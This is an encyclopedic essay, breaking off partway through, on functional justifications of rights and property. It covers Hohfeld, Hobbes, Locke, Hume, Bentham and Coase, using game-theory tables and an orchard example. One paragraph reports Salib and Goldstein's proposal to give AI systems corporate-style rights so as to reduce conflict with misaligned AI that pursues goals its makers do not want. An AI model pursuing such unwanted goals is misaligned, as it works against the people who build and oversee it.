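# Functional justifications of rights, from social-contract theory to artificial agents

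## What it means to justify a right by what it does

A functional justification defends a right by the useful effects of people recognising it, such as keeping the peace, letting people coordinate their plans, or leaving them better off. A status-based justification defends a right by what its holder is, for example a conscious being or a rational person. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume gave the classic statements of the functional approach in their accounts of property. Economists and game theorists later expressed it mathematically, and a few lawyers and philosophers now apply it to artificial agents.

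The two approaches can support the same verdict in a dispute for different reasons. Suppose Anna plants apple trees on unclaimed ground and tends them for six years. In the seventh autumn, Ben begins to pick the apples. Anna tells him to stop, and he answers that the ground was never hers.

A status theorist bases Anna's right on facts about Anna. She is a person with purposes of her own and she did the work on the trees, so Ben wrongs her if he takes the fruit, whatever the effect on next year's harvest. Status theorists disagree about how much she is entitled to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) contrasts Robert Nozick, for whom a person's rights extend to whatever property she has acquired, with "left-libertarians", who combine ownership of oneself with initially equal shares in the world. On the left-libertarian view, Ben might be entitled to some of the ground,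 or to a payment for it.

A functional theorist justifies Anna's right to her apples by the rule's effect on everyone who might plant a tree. If strangers may strip an orchard, planters will spend autumn nights guarding their trees, and many people will not plant at all. A rule that gives the crop to the planter prevents this, so Anna keeps her apples. But her right then depends on contingent facts. If some other rule produced as many apples with as little fighting, she would have no special complaint when the valley's residents adopted it. A monastery or a trading company that had planted the trees would have a right to the crop on the same grounds, since the argument requires only a planter that responds to the rule.

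Critics usually target that dependence on facts. If rights are only as good as their effects, they ask, why not have a rule of framing an innocent man whenever this would prevent a major riot? Status-based rights rule this out, but they can be too rigid. Thomas Nagel, who defends the status view, concedes that some evils are great enough to justify killing or torturing an innocent person to prevent them, so he has to explain how consequences can count after he has excluded them. Status theorists also struggle to explain the details of rights. People tolerate more deceit in a political campaign than in advertising or a courtroom, and it is hard to derive that pattern from the dignity of the speaker. A functional theorist can explain it by the different interests at stake.

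### The parts of a right

A right, in the broadest sense, is an entitlement to act or not act, or to have others act or not act. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) showed that the word covers several different relations.

- Anna has a *liberty* to do something if she has no duty not to do it. (Hohfeld's own word was "privilege".)
- She has a *claim* that Ben do something, or refrain from it, if Ben owes her a duty to that effect.
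- She has a *power* if she can change her own or someone else's liberties, claims and duties, as people do when they promise, sell or give permission.

Hohfeld added the *immunity*, which Anna has when others lack the power to change her position. The difference between a liberty and a claim matters most for what follows. Before anyone owned the ground, Anna and Ben were both at liberty to pick the same apple, and neither had a duty to let the other have it. Both could act within their rights and still end up fighting. The same is true of everyone in Hobbes's state of nature, which has no common authority or shared enforceable rules. Everyone there may defend herself, and nobody has a claim against attack.

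Property is a bundle of these relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) says that title to a tangible thing typically comprises a liberty to use it, a claim to exclusive possession, a power to license others to enter or use it, and a power to transfer the title. Anna may prune or fell her trees, Ben must keep off, she can invite him in to pick, and she can sell him the orchard. Some theorists prefer to think of ownership as a single relation between a person and a thing, but the bundle picture is useful for functional arguments because a good argument for one part of the bundle may not support another. The need to encourage planting supports Anna's claim to the crop, but much less clearly settles who should have the orchard if she dies without disposing of it. John Stuart Mill thought that the principle of private property did not imply that such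 property should pass to the owner's children.

Functional justification is easily confused with the philosophical debate about "the function of rights", which concerns what all rights have in common. Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, while interest theorists hold that it makes its holder better off. Neither theory is enough by itself to determine which rights to recognise. A functional justification may even rest on benefits to people other than the holder. Joseph Raz, an interest theorist, for example, grounds a journalist's right to protect her sources in the public's interest in independent media, and critics have asked how that fits his own definition of a right.

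Rights holders need not be human. A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name, such as a business corporation. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the private law rights that corporations already have (to make contracts, own property and sue for harm). Their aim is to lower the risk of conflict with misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers or users do not want.

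### How a functional argument runs

A functional argument has three steps: describing what happens without the rule, showing how the rule changes that, and giving the people who must live under the rule a reason to care about the change. It can fail at any step.

The description of life without the rule is a prediction, and usually a loose one. Critics of instrumental theories (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for theories that treat rights as means to good results) object that this looseness lets a theorist start from the right she favours and work back to a "just so" story that supports it. This is a fair warning about method, but it hardly refutes the theories, because predictions about orchards can be checked and shown to be wrong.

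Justifying a rule by what it does also requires showing that it is better than the alternative rules, not just better than having none. Any society that wants to avoid conflict needs some rules about who may use what, and writers have cited this need as an argument for private property. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on property points out, this need establishes only that there should be property rules of some kind. The valley's residents could hold the orchard in common, with rules to secure fair access, or manage it collectively through a council. Some societies have lasted for millennia without private property in land.

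To compare full ownership with a narrower right, suppose Anna had only a right to her actual use of the land. Ben could then stroll through the orchard as long as he harmed nothing. This rule seems more generous, but it requires every passer-by to find out what Anna is doing with the land and whether his own plans would interfere. The rule "If it is not yours, keep off" requires almost no knowledge, but it also forbids harmless strolls. A functional defence of full ownership has to show that the rule's simplicity justifies this restriction.

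Authors most often skip the last step. That the valley as a whole grows more apples is not obviously a reason for Ben, who has no trees, to accept the rule. One response is to assume as little as possible about him. Contractarians, who follow Hobbes, try to show that even a person who cares only for his own ends does better under the rule. Contractualists instead assume people who already want to treat one another as free and equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* records an objection to relying only on selfishness, which is that people who can in fact trust each other may find rules designed for knaves silly and wasteful.

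### Peace, coordination and efficiency

Defenders of rights appeal to three functions in particular. A right prevents conflict when people would otherwise fight over a thing or spend effort guarding it. It coordinates people when several arrangements would work and they mainly need to settle on the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* explains that the law can sometimes coordinate people just by publishing a rule. If the rule leads each person to expect the others to follow it, each has a reason to follow it too, even without a penalty. A right serves efficiency when it increases the benefit people get from what they have.

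Economists measure efficiency in two ways. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A change is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still have some gain left, whether or not they actually compensate them.

Suppose fencing the orchard is worth 10 to Anna but leaves Ben 4 worse off, because he must walk round it. If she pays him 5, both gain, so the fence and the payment together are a Pareto improvement. If she pays him nothing, the fence still passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, but Ben remains 4 worse off. Analysts who apply the test usually measure gains and losses by what people would pay, which depends on what they can afford. Ben's 4 may be small because the walk is short or because he is poor, and analysts cannot tell which from the figure alone.

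The three functions can pull apart. A rule that nobody may ever pick the apples would keep the peace, and the apples would rot.

### Reading a payoff matrix

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes these differences exact. Suppose Ben now has an orchard too, and every autumn he and Anna each decide independently whether to leave the other's fruit alone or raid it. Each cell of the table shows the payoffs for one combination of choices, with Anna's first and Ben's second. Higher numbers are better.

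| | Ben leaves | Ben raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna leaves** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Anna raids** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, if Ben leaves Anna's fruit alone, she gets 2 by leaving his alone and 3 by raiding. If he raids, she gets 0 by holding back and 1 by raiding. She does better by raiding in either case, and so does he. They therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Mutual raiding is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own.

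The payoffs come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), where they first describe Edna Ullmann-Margalit's example of two soldiers who must each decide whether to stay at a mortar or flee. Promising to stay does not help them much, since each would still rather run. They need something that keeps them from running, as a chain would. In the orchards, a fine can have the same effect. If anyone who raids loses 2 points, raiding yields 1 against a neighbour who holds back, while holding back yields 2. Against a neighbour who raids, raiding yields −1 and holding back yields 0. Leaving the fruit alone is now the better choice in both cases. Somebody must still catch the raiders and collect the fine, and the table leaves out the cost of doing so.

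A single tree stands on the boundary between the two orchards. Each neighbour can claim the tree's whole crop or leave it, and if both claim it, they fight.

| | Ben leaves it | Ben claims it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna leaves it** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Anna claims it** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory uses these numbers for a dispute over a bottle of wine. The game has two equilibria in which each party makes a definite choice: Anna claims and Ben leaves, or the reverse. This makes it a coordination game, one with several equilibria in which each party wants to do what fits the others' choices, though here Anna and Ben prefer different equilibria. Their problem is that neither knows what the other will do. If each claims the crop half the time at random, they fight in a quarter of cases, waste the crop in another quarter, and each gains nothing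 on average.

A rule that the tree belongs to whoever's house is nearer would end the dispute without a fine, because once Anna expects Ben to claim the tree, she loses by claiming it too. But a rule favouring the farther house would work just as well. The coordination argument shows why the neighbours should have a rule, but it gives Ben no reason to think that Anna's is the right one.

### Contracts that nobody signed

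Theorists often describe the way out of such games as a social contract, but they use the phrase in different senses. It can mean an actual agreement. If Anna and Ben meet and promise to respect each other's trees, their consent binds them but nobody who didn't take part. Most modern theorists mean a hypothetical agreement, consisting of the terms that people of a specified kind would accept in a specified situation. Ben never made that agreement, so he cannot break it as he might break a promise. It binds him only through the reasons that would have led him to agree, and so only if he shares those reasons.

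A convention is a rule that each person has reason to follow because others follow it. Hume thought property began this way. Anna keeps out of Ben's orchard because he keeps out of hers, and the practice may have developed without their ever discussing it. A convention has the advantage over a hypothetical agreement that it actually exists, but it may be one that nobody would have chosen.

### Explaining a right and justifying it

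Showing that a right exists because it does something useful explains the right, but it does not show that anyone ought to uphold it. This is the standing difficulty for the approach. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson found that almost any norm, good or bad, can take hold and last where enough people are willing to punish those who break it. Honour killing is one example. Where no strong institution keeps public order, killing members of a rival group may deter insults by signalling a readiness for revenge. The practice therefore has a function, but it also risks setting off cycles of violence.

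A similar problem arises for property. If people fight over everything until they have nothing to gain from more fighting, and then agree to respect whatever each side holds, some may by then hold others as slaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on property raises this objection to Hume, arguing that nothing in his account prevents the convention from ratifying slavery.

A functional theorist can reply that a right must benefit everyone it binds, including the slave, but this requirement may not rule out slavery. If the alternative is to go on fighting and be killed, even the slave may gain from the settlement. Whether he gains depends on the starting point, so the theorist can exclude slavery by starting from a position in which each person already controls her own body. But then she has assumed one right to justify the others, and she still has to explain where that right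 came from.

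## Hobbes, Locke and Hume: property as a remedy for conflict (1651–1751)

Hobbes and Hume both tried to explain property without assuming that anyone already owned anything. Hobbes, publishing in 1651 at the end of the English Civil War, held that only a government could create property. Hume, writing between 1739 and 1751, thought that people could establish it themselves, once each saw that the others would leave his goods alone if he left theirs alone. John Locke's *Two Treatises* (1689) instead began from each person's right of ownership over himself.

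### Why equals fight

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. He grants that some are stronger or quicker than others, but argues that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a trick or by joining with others in the same danger, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. He thinks minds differ even less, because practical judgement comes from experience, which everybody gains with time. As proof, he jokes that people are usually content with a share when it is equal, and every man is content with his own wisdom.

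Hobbes argues that equality leads to war because it gives everyone hope of getting what they want. If Ben had no chance against Anna, he would leave her apples alone. Because he does have a chance, and they cannot both have the apples, they become enemies. In Hobbes's own, similar example, anyone who plants, sows or builds a good house can expect others to come in a group and take what they have produced, and perhaps their life or liberty too. The new occupants then have to fear the next group.

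Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (his word for distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, as Ben does. Distrust makes them attack for safety, and this spreads the fighting to people who want nothing from their neighbours. A man who fears attack does best to strike first and master as many others as he can. Some people also enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, so even a peaceable man has to expand, or he would in time face enemies too strong for him. Glory makes people fight over signs of disrespect, such as a smile or a different opinion.

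War in this sense need not involve much fighting. Hobbes compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Readiness to fight is itself harmful, because nobody will farm, build or trade by sea without some confidence of keeping the proceeds.

Hobbes asked his readers to look for evidence in their own habits. They lock their doors at night, and lock their chests against their own servants, even with laws and officers to protect them. He admitted that the world had never all been in this state of war at once. He thought that people in many parts of America lived in it, though he had never been there, and that civil wars showed how others could fall into it. His last example, the kings of his day, is awkward. They had no common power over them and kept guns and spies trained on one another, yet Hobbes himself says that they upheld the industry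 of their subjects, who therefore escaped the misery of the state of nature. The lack of a common authority therefore produces that misery only when the parties are also so exposed to one another that they cannot get on with their work.

In Hobbes's state of nature, nobody owns anything. A person has only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it. Each person has a "right of nature" to use anything that may help him survive, including another person's body, but in Hohfeld's terms this right is a bare liberty, meaning that others have no duty to respect it.

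### Covenants and the Fool

Hobbes argues that people can use reason to find a way out of conflict. Each person should give up his right to all things if the others do too, and keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, a later chapter, lists some rights that people must keep when they make peace, including the government of their own bodies, the use of air and water, and freedom to move about. Hobbes insists on equal terms for a practical reason. Even if nature had made people unequal, he argues, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone must acknowledge everyone else as an equal.

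This explains a person's right to her own body functionally, as one of the terms without which others would go on fighting. But on this account the right extends only to people who can hold out for such terms. In his chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes also holds that promises made from fear are binding in the state of nature. A man who promises to serve an enemy in return for his life must do so, and a weak prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one must keep it unless a new cause for fear arises.

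Agreeing to peace does not secure it. Suppose Anna is to help with Ben's harvest this week, and he with hers the next. Hobbes calls this kind of agreement, in which one side has to trust the other, a covenant. Once Anna has done her week's work, Ben's crop is in and only his word binds him to return the favour. Hobbes thought words were too weak to hold back ambition, greed and anger. He concluded that in the state of nature any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant of mutual trust, and that whoever performs first hands himself over to his enemy. Promising to respect each other's goods helps no more than promising helped the soldiers at the mortar because, as Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2024* (2024) points out, keeping the promise poses the same problem again.

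Hobbes's remedy is a power strong enough to make the punishment for breaking an agreement outweigh the gain, as the fine did when it kept the neighbours out of each other's orchards. He holds that property begins when such a power exists. The sovereign secures what people acquire by contract, which they receive in return for giving up their right to everything.

Hobbes then argues against an opponent he calls the Fool, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The line paraphrases a psalm in which the fool denies God (Springborg 2010, *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*). The Fool accepts that people make covenants and call breaking them injustice, but he asks why he should keep one when breaking it would benefit him.

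Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other side has already done its part, or where some power can enforce the bargain. He argues that a man should judge an action by what he could foresee, so a breach that turns out well by luck was still unreasonable. He also argues that nobody in a state of war can survive without allies. A man who breaks his word shows his allies that he thinks it reasonable to deceive them. They will then keep him only by mistake, and he cannot rely on other people's mistakes for his safety.

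This argument works well against a man who cheats openly or often, but less well against one who will probably escape notice. If he would gain 10 from a breach and lose 200 if discovered, he gains on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 5 per cent. Hobbes could answer that no sane man would risk death at such odds, but few breaches carry that penalty. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. If the fear of losing allies can make people keep some covenants in a state of war, then they can cooperate to some extent without a sovereign, a possibility Hume would later emphasise.

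### Animals, bridges and idols

Hobbes thought that covenants with animals were impossible because a covenant needs acceptance on both sides. Animals do not understand speech, so they can neither accept a right from us nor transfer one to us. His argument here depends on what a party can understand and agree to, not on whether it has a soul or matters less than people do.

Holding property does not require this ability. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes defines a person as someone whose words or actions count either as his own or as representing those of another man or thing. The word comes from the Latin for an actor's mask. Someone who represents another is an "actor", and whoever owns the actor's actions is the "author" of those actions. If a landowner sends an agent to sell a field, the landowner is the author of the sale, and the sale binds him.

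A church, a hospital or a bridge can also have a representative, such as a rector, a master or an overseer. A bridge cannot authorise its overseer, so its owners or governors authorise him to have it kept in repair. Guardians represent children and the insane in much the same way. Hobbes even includes the pagan gods, which he considered figments of the brain, because they held possessions and rights through officers the state appointed. All this requires a government, because without one nobody has dominion over the thing or the child, so nobody can authorise a representative.

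Hobbes therefore treats making an agreement and holding property separately. A party must understand an agreement to be bound by it, but something with no mind can hold goods if a state arranges it and a human acts on the owner's behalf.

### Locke on labour and yield

In the *Second Treatise* (1689), the main rival to Hobbes's account, Locke argues that property is older than government. He asks how anyone came to own a part of the earth if God gave it to mankind in common. His answer is that every man has a property in his own person, and therefore in the labour of his body and the work of his hands. When he picks an apple or ploughs a field, he mixes his labour with it. This joins something of his own to it and so makes it his, at least where he leaves enough and as good for others. The argument is status-based, and it implies that Anna has a right to her trees before there is any state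 to enforce it.

Other people might still complain that the ground had been theirs too. Locke replies that enclosure leaves more land for them. He argues that a man who encloses ten acres, and lives better from them than he could from a hundred left to nature, may truly be said to give ninety acres to mankind. He then says that ten to one is far too low and that the true ratio is nearer a hundred to one, since by his estimate a thousand acres of wild land in America yield no more than ten equally fertile acres in Devon. At that rate, the encloser could live as well from one acre as from a hundred wild ones, and leave ninety-nine to everyone else.

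Locke did not measure yields, and he put the American comparison to his readers as a question. Even if he was right about the yields, he compared cultivated land with wild land, and a defence of private property needs a comparison with land that people cultivate together. The ninety acres are a gift to others only if the encloser leaves them unfenced. If he fences them too, others gain only from what he sells or pays them. Locke's reasoning would also give English settlers who ploughed land in America a better title to it than people who had hunted over it for generations.

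Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property* (1740), rejects the labour argument in a footnote, without naming Locke. Hume argues that people come to possess a meadow by grazing cattle on it, though they have hardly joined their labour to the grass. Strictly speaking, people never join their labour to anything; they only alter the thing, which puts them in a certain relation to it. He also thinks the argument relies needlessly on another rule of property, under which an owner acquires whatever becomes attached to what he has. His deeper objection, made elsewhere in the same book, is that the words "property" and "right" cannot be used to explain where justice comes from, because they mean nothing until rules of justice exist.

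### How possession becomes stable without a promise

Hume's *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740), a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, starts from human weakness. A lion has great needs and the strength to meet them, and a sheep has little strength but needs only grass. People have great needs but feeble bodies. They compensate by living together, which lets them combine their strength, specialise, and help one another through bad luck. Nobody had to work out these benefits in advance, because children learn them in their families.

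Hume saw partiality as the obstacle. He thought most people care more about their family and friends taken together than about themselves, and that philosophers who described people as purely selfish were describing monsters. But he considered this generosity almost as dangerous to a large society as selfishness, since a father who takes a neighbour's apples for his children leaves the neighbour as hungry as if he had taken them for himself.

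Partiality causes trouble particularly over external possessions, because a thief can carry them off undamaged and there are never enough for everyone. Nobody can take away the satisfactions of our minds, and although others can injure our bodies, Hume says that they gain nothing by it. People therefore need some way to make their possessions as secure as their minds and bodies.

They get it through a convention like the one between Anna and Ben. Each sees that they benefit from restraint if the other shows it too, and lets the other know this. Once both know it, both show restraint. Neither has promised anything, and Hume denies that a promise could explain the practice, because promising is itself a convention that people had to develop. His example is two men rowing a boat. Each pulls his oar because the other is pulling his, without their needing to discuss it.

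According to Hume, the rule of property gains force slowly, as people break it, suffer for it, and come to trust that others have learned the same lesson. Languages and the use of gold and silver as money developed in the same way. At first, self-interest alone leads people to restrain their greed. Whether human nature is good or wicked does not matter, as long as people have the sense to see that they gain more through restraint than in a free-for-all.

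Hobbes and Hume describe the temptation to cheat differently. In Hobbes's covenant, one party gains by breaking his word after the other has kept his, whereas in Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, each gains by pulling if the other does. Which account fits property better depends largely on how quickly cheating is noticed. When a rower stops, the boat turns at once, but someone who robs a stranger in a large town may never face any consequences. Hume acknowledges that in a tribe or nation, people feel their common interest in keeping the rules more remotely and do not so readily notice that each breach leads to disorder.

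Hume also recognizes that a single just act can do harm. Someone who returns a great fortune to a miser or a seditious bigot acts justly, but the public is worse off. Hume replies that the benefit comes from the whole scheme, and that people cannot separate the good cases from the bad without losing it. He adds that every individual gains from the scheme on balance, because without it society would dissolve, which is worse than anything that can happen to a person within society. But this argument only compares his rules with having none, so it would equally support a scheme under which the miser's fortune went to the poor when he died.

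Hume argues that people start to follow the rule out of interest but call it virtuous because of sympathy. Injustice displeases us even when it is too distant to affect our interests, because we share the victims' uneasiness, and we then extend the same judgement to our own conduct.

### When justice is useful

In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume tests his account by imagining life without each of the conditions that matter and asking whether property would survive. These conditions, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice, are people's limited generosity and a moderate scarcity of goods that easily change hands.

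Hume argues that people would not divide up goods if nature supplied everything anyone could want. They already leave air and water undivided. He notes, citing Genesis, that where land was plentiful and water scarce, people have owned the water and left the land in common. If everyone cared for others as much as for himself, property boundaries would also be pointless, as they nearly are between husband and wife. Religious enthusiasts have often tried to hold their goods in common, and Hume thinks only their returning selfishness drove them back to separate property.

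Extreme want has the same effect as extreme plenty. Survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them, whoever owns it, and magistrates open private granaries without the owners' consent even in lesser emergencies. A good man who falls among ruffians, beyond the protection of the law, may arm himself with the first sword he can reach.

A defender of status-based rights can accept most of these verdicts but explain them differently. On her view, the owner of the granary keeps his right throughout, and the hungry may override it but owe him payment afterwards. On Hume's view, strict justice is suspended until the emergency ends, so it is harder to explain why anyone would owe the owner for the grain.

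### Which goods go to whom

A rule that possession must be stable is no use until people know who possesses what. Hume rejects the obvious way of deciding this, which is to give each thing to the person it suits best. A thing may suit several people, each of whom will judge in his own favour, so the rule would cause the quarrels it was supposed to end. For the same reason, he rejects a rule that rewards virtue with property.

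Hume concedes that equal shares of property, improved by industry, would give everyone the necessities and most of the comforts of life, and that inequality takes more satisfaction from the poor than it adds to the rich. But he argues that people differ in skill and diligence, so equal holdings would soon become unequal. To prevent this, a government would have to discourage work and inspect everyone's affairs, and such powers would soon turn into tyranny. These objections apply to perfect equality maintained by force and have little bearing on a modest tax on large estates.

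The rules that Hume does endorse in the *Treatise* ask nothing about merit or need.

| Rule | Who gets the thing | Hume's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Present possession | Whoever holds it when a society first forms | People grow attached to what they have and will readily agree to keep it |
| Occupation | Whoever possesses it first | A thing without an owner invites violence |
| Prescription | Whoever has held it for a long time | Old titles become too obscure to trace |
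| Accession | The owner of the thing it is closely connected with | The mind passes easily from a garden to its fruit |
| Succession | The owner's children or near relations | People work and save more when their heirs will benefit |

The rule of present possession applies only when society is founded, because afterwards it would make every thief the owner of what he had stolen. All the rules depend heavily on chance. Hume admits in *Of the transference of property by consent* that goods therefore often end up with people they do not suit, and that owners need to be able to transfer them.

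Hume was unsure how far the public interest explains these rules, and in a footnote he suspected that the imagination fixes most of them. For example, an umpire dividing three bottles, of Rhenish, burgundy and port, among a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard will naturally give each man the product of his own country. A hunter who has run a hare to exhaustion resents a stranger who rushes in and seizes it, but a man reaching for an apple has no complaint if somebody quicker picks it first. Hume thought some cases impossible to decide, such as which of two groups of Greek colonists owned a deserted city. Each group had sent a messenger to claim it, and the slower runner, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear and fixed it in the gate before his rival arrived.

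In the *Enquiry*, Hume gave usefulness the larger role. When the public interest requires some rule but does not favour any one of several, he says, people seize on even the slightest analogy, such as first possession, to avoid endless dispute. Hobbes had said something similar when he called first seizure a natural lottery for things that people can neither divide nor share. Neither man thought that the first possessor deserved the thing. The rule is useful because everyone can usually tell who came first.

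### The sensible knave

At the end of the second *Enquiry*, Hume returns to the Fool's question. A "sensible knave" agrees that society needs property and that honesty is good general policy. He follows the rule in ordinary cases but cheats when he can add to his fortune without much damage to the social order. Hume concedes that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be difficult to find one that convinces him.

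Hume nevertheless offers some reasons for honesty. Honest people dislike treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it, and they value peace of mind and self-respect. Knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation tend to meet a temptation they cannot resist, and then lose their reputation and everybody's trust. Even those who escape discovery have given up their character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The warning about temptation is close to Hobbes's reply to the Fool and has the same limits. The other reasons appeal to feelings the knave may not have, and Hume admits that a man without them has lost a considerable motive to virtue.

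The usefulness of a rule, then, does not give each person a reason to keep it on every occasion. *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (Sayre-McCord, 2014) explains why Hume's general theory of virtue makes this problem harder to solve. For Hume, an action is virtuous only as a sign of a good motive. That motive cannot be the wish to act virtuously, because we would first have to know which actions were virtuous, and the explanation would be circular. Kind people act from a wish to help, but the motive for justice is harder to find, because returning the miser's money may serve neither one's own interest nor the public's. Marcia Baron concluded that Hume was passing on a noble lie, and David Gauthier suspected that Hume had noticed an error here and concealed it. Sayre-McCord defends the account as consistent and sincere.

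In practice Hume relied a good deal on upbringing. Parents teach their children to think theft shameful, politicians encourage the same feeling, and people who care about their reputation make honesty a fixed rule. This may keep most people honest, but it does not show the knave that he has made a mistake.

### Creatures too weak to resist

*Of Justice* also contains the passage that has troubled Hume's readers most. Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He writes that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. They could have no right or property against us. They would keep their possessions only by our permission, and only our compassion and kindness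 would restrain us. Hume does not call this society, because society supposes a degree of equality. He concludes that rules of justice and property would never arise, because we would suffer no inconvenience from using our power and the rules would be useless.

Although the creatures have reason and feel resentment, they fall outside justice because they lack the power to make trouble. Hume says that animals are plainly in this position. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves equally far above the Indians of America, and abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of them. In many nations, he says, men have reduced women to a similar slavery and denied them all property, though he thinks women are commonly able to break up the men's alliance through charm and social skill and win a share in the rights of society.

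The usual objection to Hume's view is that it licenses domination. Cruise (2020) reports in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice* that Brian Barry in 1989 and Martha Nussbaum in 2006 both worried that the view cannot account for what is wrong with oppression. The theory even seems to reward oppression, since a people that disarmed another so thoroughly that it could never resist again would no longer owe it any duties of justice.

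Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, proposes a more charitable reading. She points out that the *Treatise* had not made equality of power a condition of justice, and thinks Hume added it after reflecting on the position of women. The *Treatise* had a chapter on the special duties of chastity that social conventions imposed on women, so he had reason to wonder whether women were parties to those conventions or whether men had made the rules for them. Baier also notes a slip in Hume's argument. He seems to assume that a convention protects only the creatures who help make it, but children can have rights under laws they did not make. On her reading, he means only that nobody can depend on the conventions of the strong to protect the weak.

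This reading makes the passage a warning instead of a permission. It fits the lines on Indians and women well, because Hume writes there of a temptation and a "severe tyranny", words people don't use for conduct they think innocent. It also fits his account of how justice spreads from the family to a society and then to several societies, as people develop mutually beneficial dealings. It fits the sentence about the weak creatures less well, because Hume is describing our obligations there and says that justice would not bind us.

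Cruise thinks Barry and Nussbaum underestimate what a follower of Hume can say about oppression. He draws on Hume's theory as a whole, and denies that Hume valued justice only as a means to each person's own interest. On the reading he calls Humean Functionalism, justice comes from conventions that solve important shared problems in a way people would approve of from what Hume calls the General Point of View, where they set aside their own interests and respond through sympathy. A convention that kept the peace among masters by crushing their slaves could fail this test, since anyone who sympathised with the slaves would disapprove of it.

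This defence makes the justice of a convention depend partly on whose suffering the observer takes into account, so its usefulness to the people who uphold it no longer settles whether it is just. Hume could also agree that cruelty to the weak creatures would revolt any impartial observer, but still maintain that it violated the laws of humanity and not those of justice. Contract theorists returned to the case of such excluded parties two centuries later.

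Hume's own premises do not quite support his conclusion that property for the weak would be useless because the strong have nothing to fear from them. He also defends property as an encouragement to industry, and that defence does not depend on fear. If the creatures can grow apples, and will grow more when they expect to keep some, their masters may do better by respecting the orchards and trading for the fruit. The right would be fragile, since the masters could withdraw it whenever they stood to gain more from seizure.

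Hume's claim that nobody gains by depriving us of the advantages of our bodies is open to a similar reply. A slaveholder gains a great deal by controlling another person's body. Hume lists the work of slaves, alongside the fruit of a garden, among the things an owner acquires by accession.

### Bentham on expectation

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English jurist who founded modern utilitarianism, kept Hume's standard of usefulness but went back to Hobbes's view that property begins with law. In his *Principles of the Civil Code*, which his editor Étienne Dumont first published in French in 1802, he defines property as the expectation of getting certain advantages from a thing. Without laws, a hunter may hope to keep the deer he has killed, but only while his cave stays hidden, he stays awake, and he remains stronger than his rivals. Law turns this weak hope into a settled expectation, and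 Bentham concludes that property would cease without it.

Expectation matters so much to Bentham because people make choices now based on what they expect to have later. Anna plants apple trees that will not bear for years, and borrows, builds and perhaps marries on the strength of the crop. If Ben takes it, she loses both the apples and the plans that depended on them, which hurts her more than never having had an orchard. Each loss also alarms other planters, who then work less. Bentham agreed with Hume that a more equal distribution would, other things being equal, produce more happiness. But he held that equality must give way when it conflicts with security, and that lawmakers should reduce large fortunes only gradually, for instance when an owner dies without near relations.

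The argument supports protecting any expectations the law has created, however it created them, including those of slaveholders. Bentham thought slavery a great evil, but he wanted to end it gradually, partly out of concern for the owners' fortunes.

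## Property as a means to efficiency (from 1960)

Hume and Bentham thought that secure property encouraged people to work, but neither tried to specify when this benefit would outweigh the effort of enforcing it. In the 1960s two economists in the United States, Ronald Coase and Harold Demsetz, made the argument more precise. Coase asked whether production depends on which of two neighbours holds a right, and Demsetz asked when a right is worth having.

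### The rancher and the farmer

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, attacked the usual view of externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on someone other than the person who decides on it. One example is the smoke that a factory sends over its neighbours' gardens. Most economists of the time wanted to make the factory owner pay for the damage, tax him or move him elsewhere. Coase replied that clearing the air harms the owner, just as the smoke harms the neighbours, so the question is which harm is worse.

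One of Coase's examples is an English lawsuit of 1879. A London confectioner had used two mortars in his kitchen for decades when a doctor next door built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. The doctor could not listen to his patients' chests over the noise, and he won a court order stopping the machinery. The mortars had done him no harm until he chose that spot for his room, so in Coase's view both men caused the damage.

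Coase worked out the consequences for a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. The crop sells for $1 a ton.

| Steers in the herd | Crop lost each year (tons) | Extra loss from the last steer (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |

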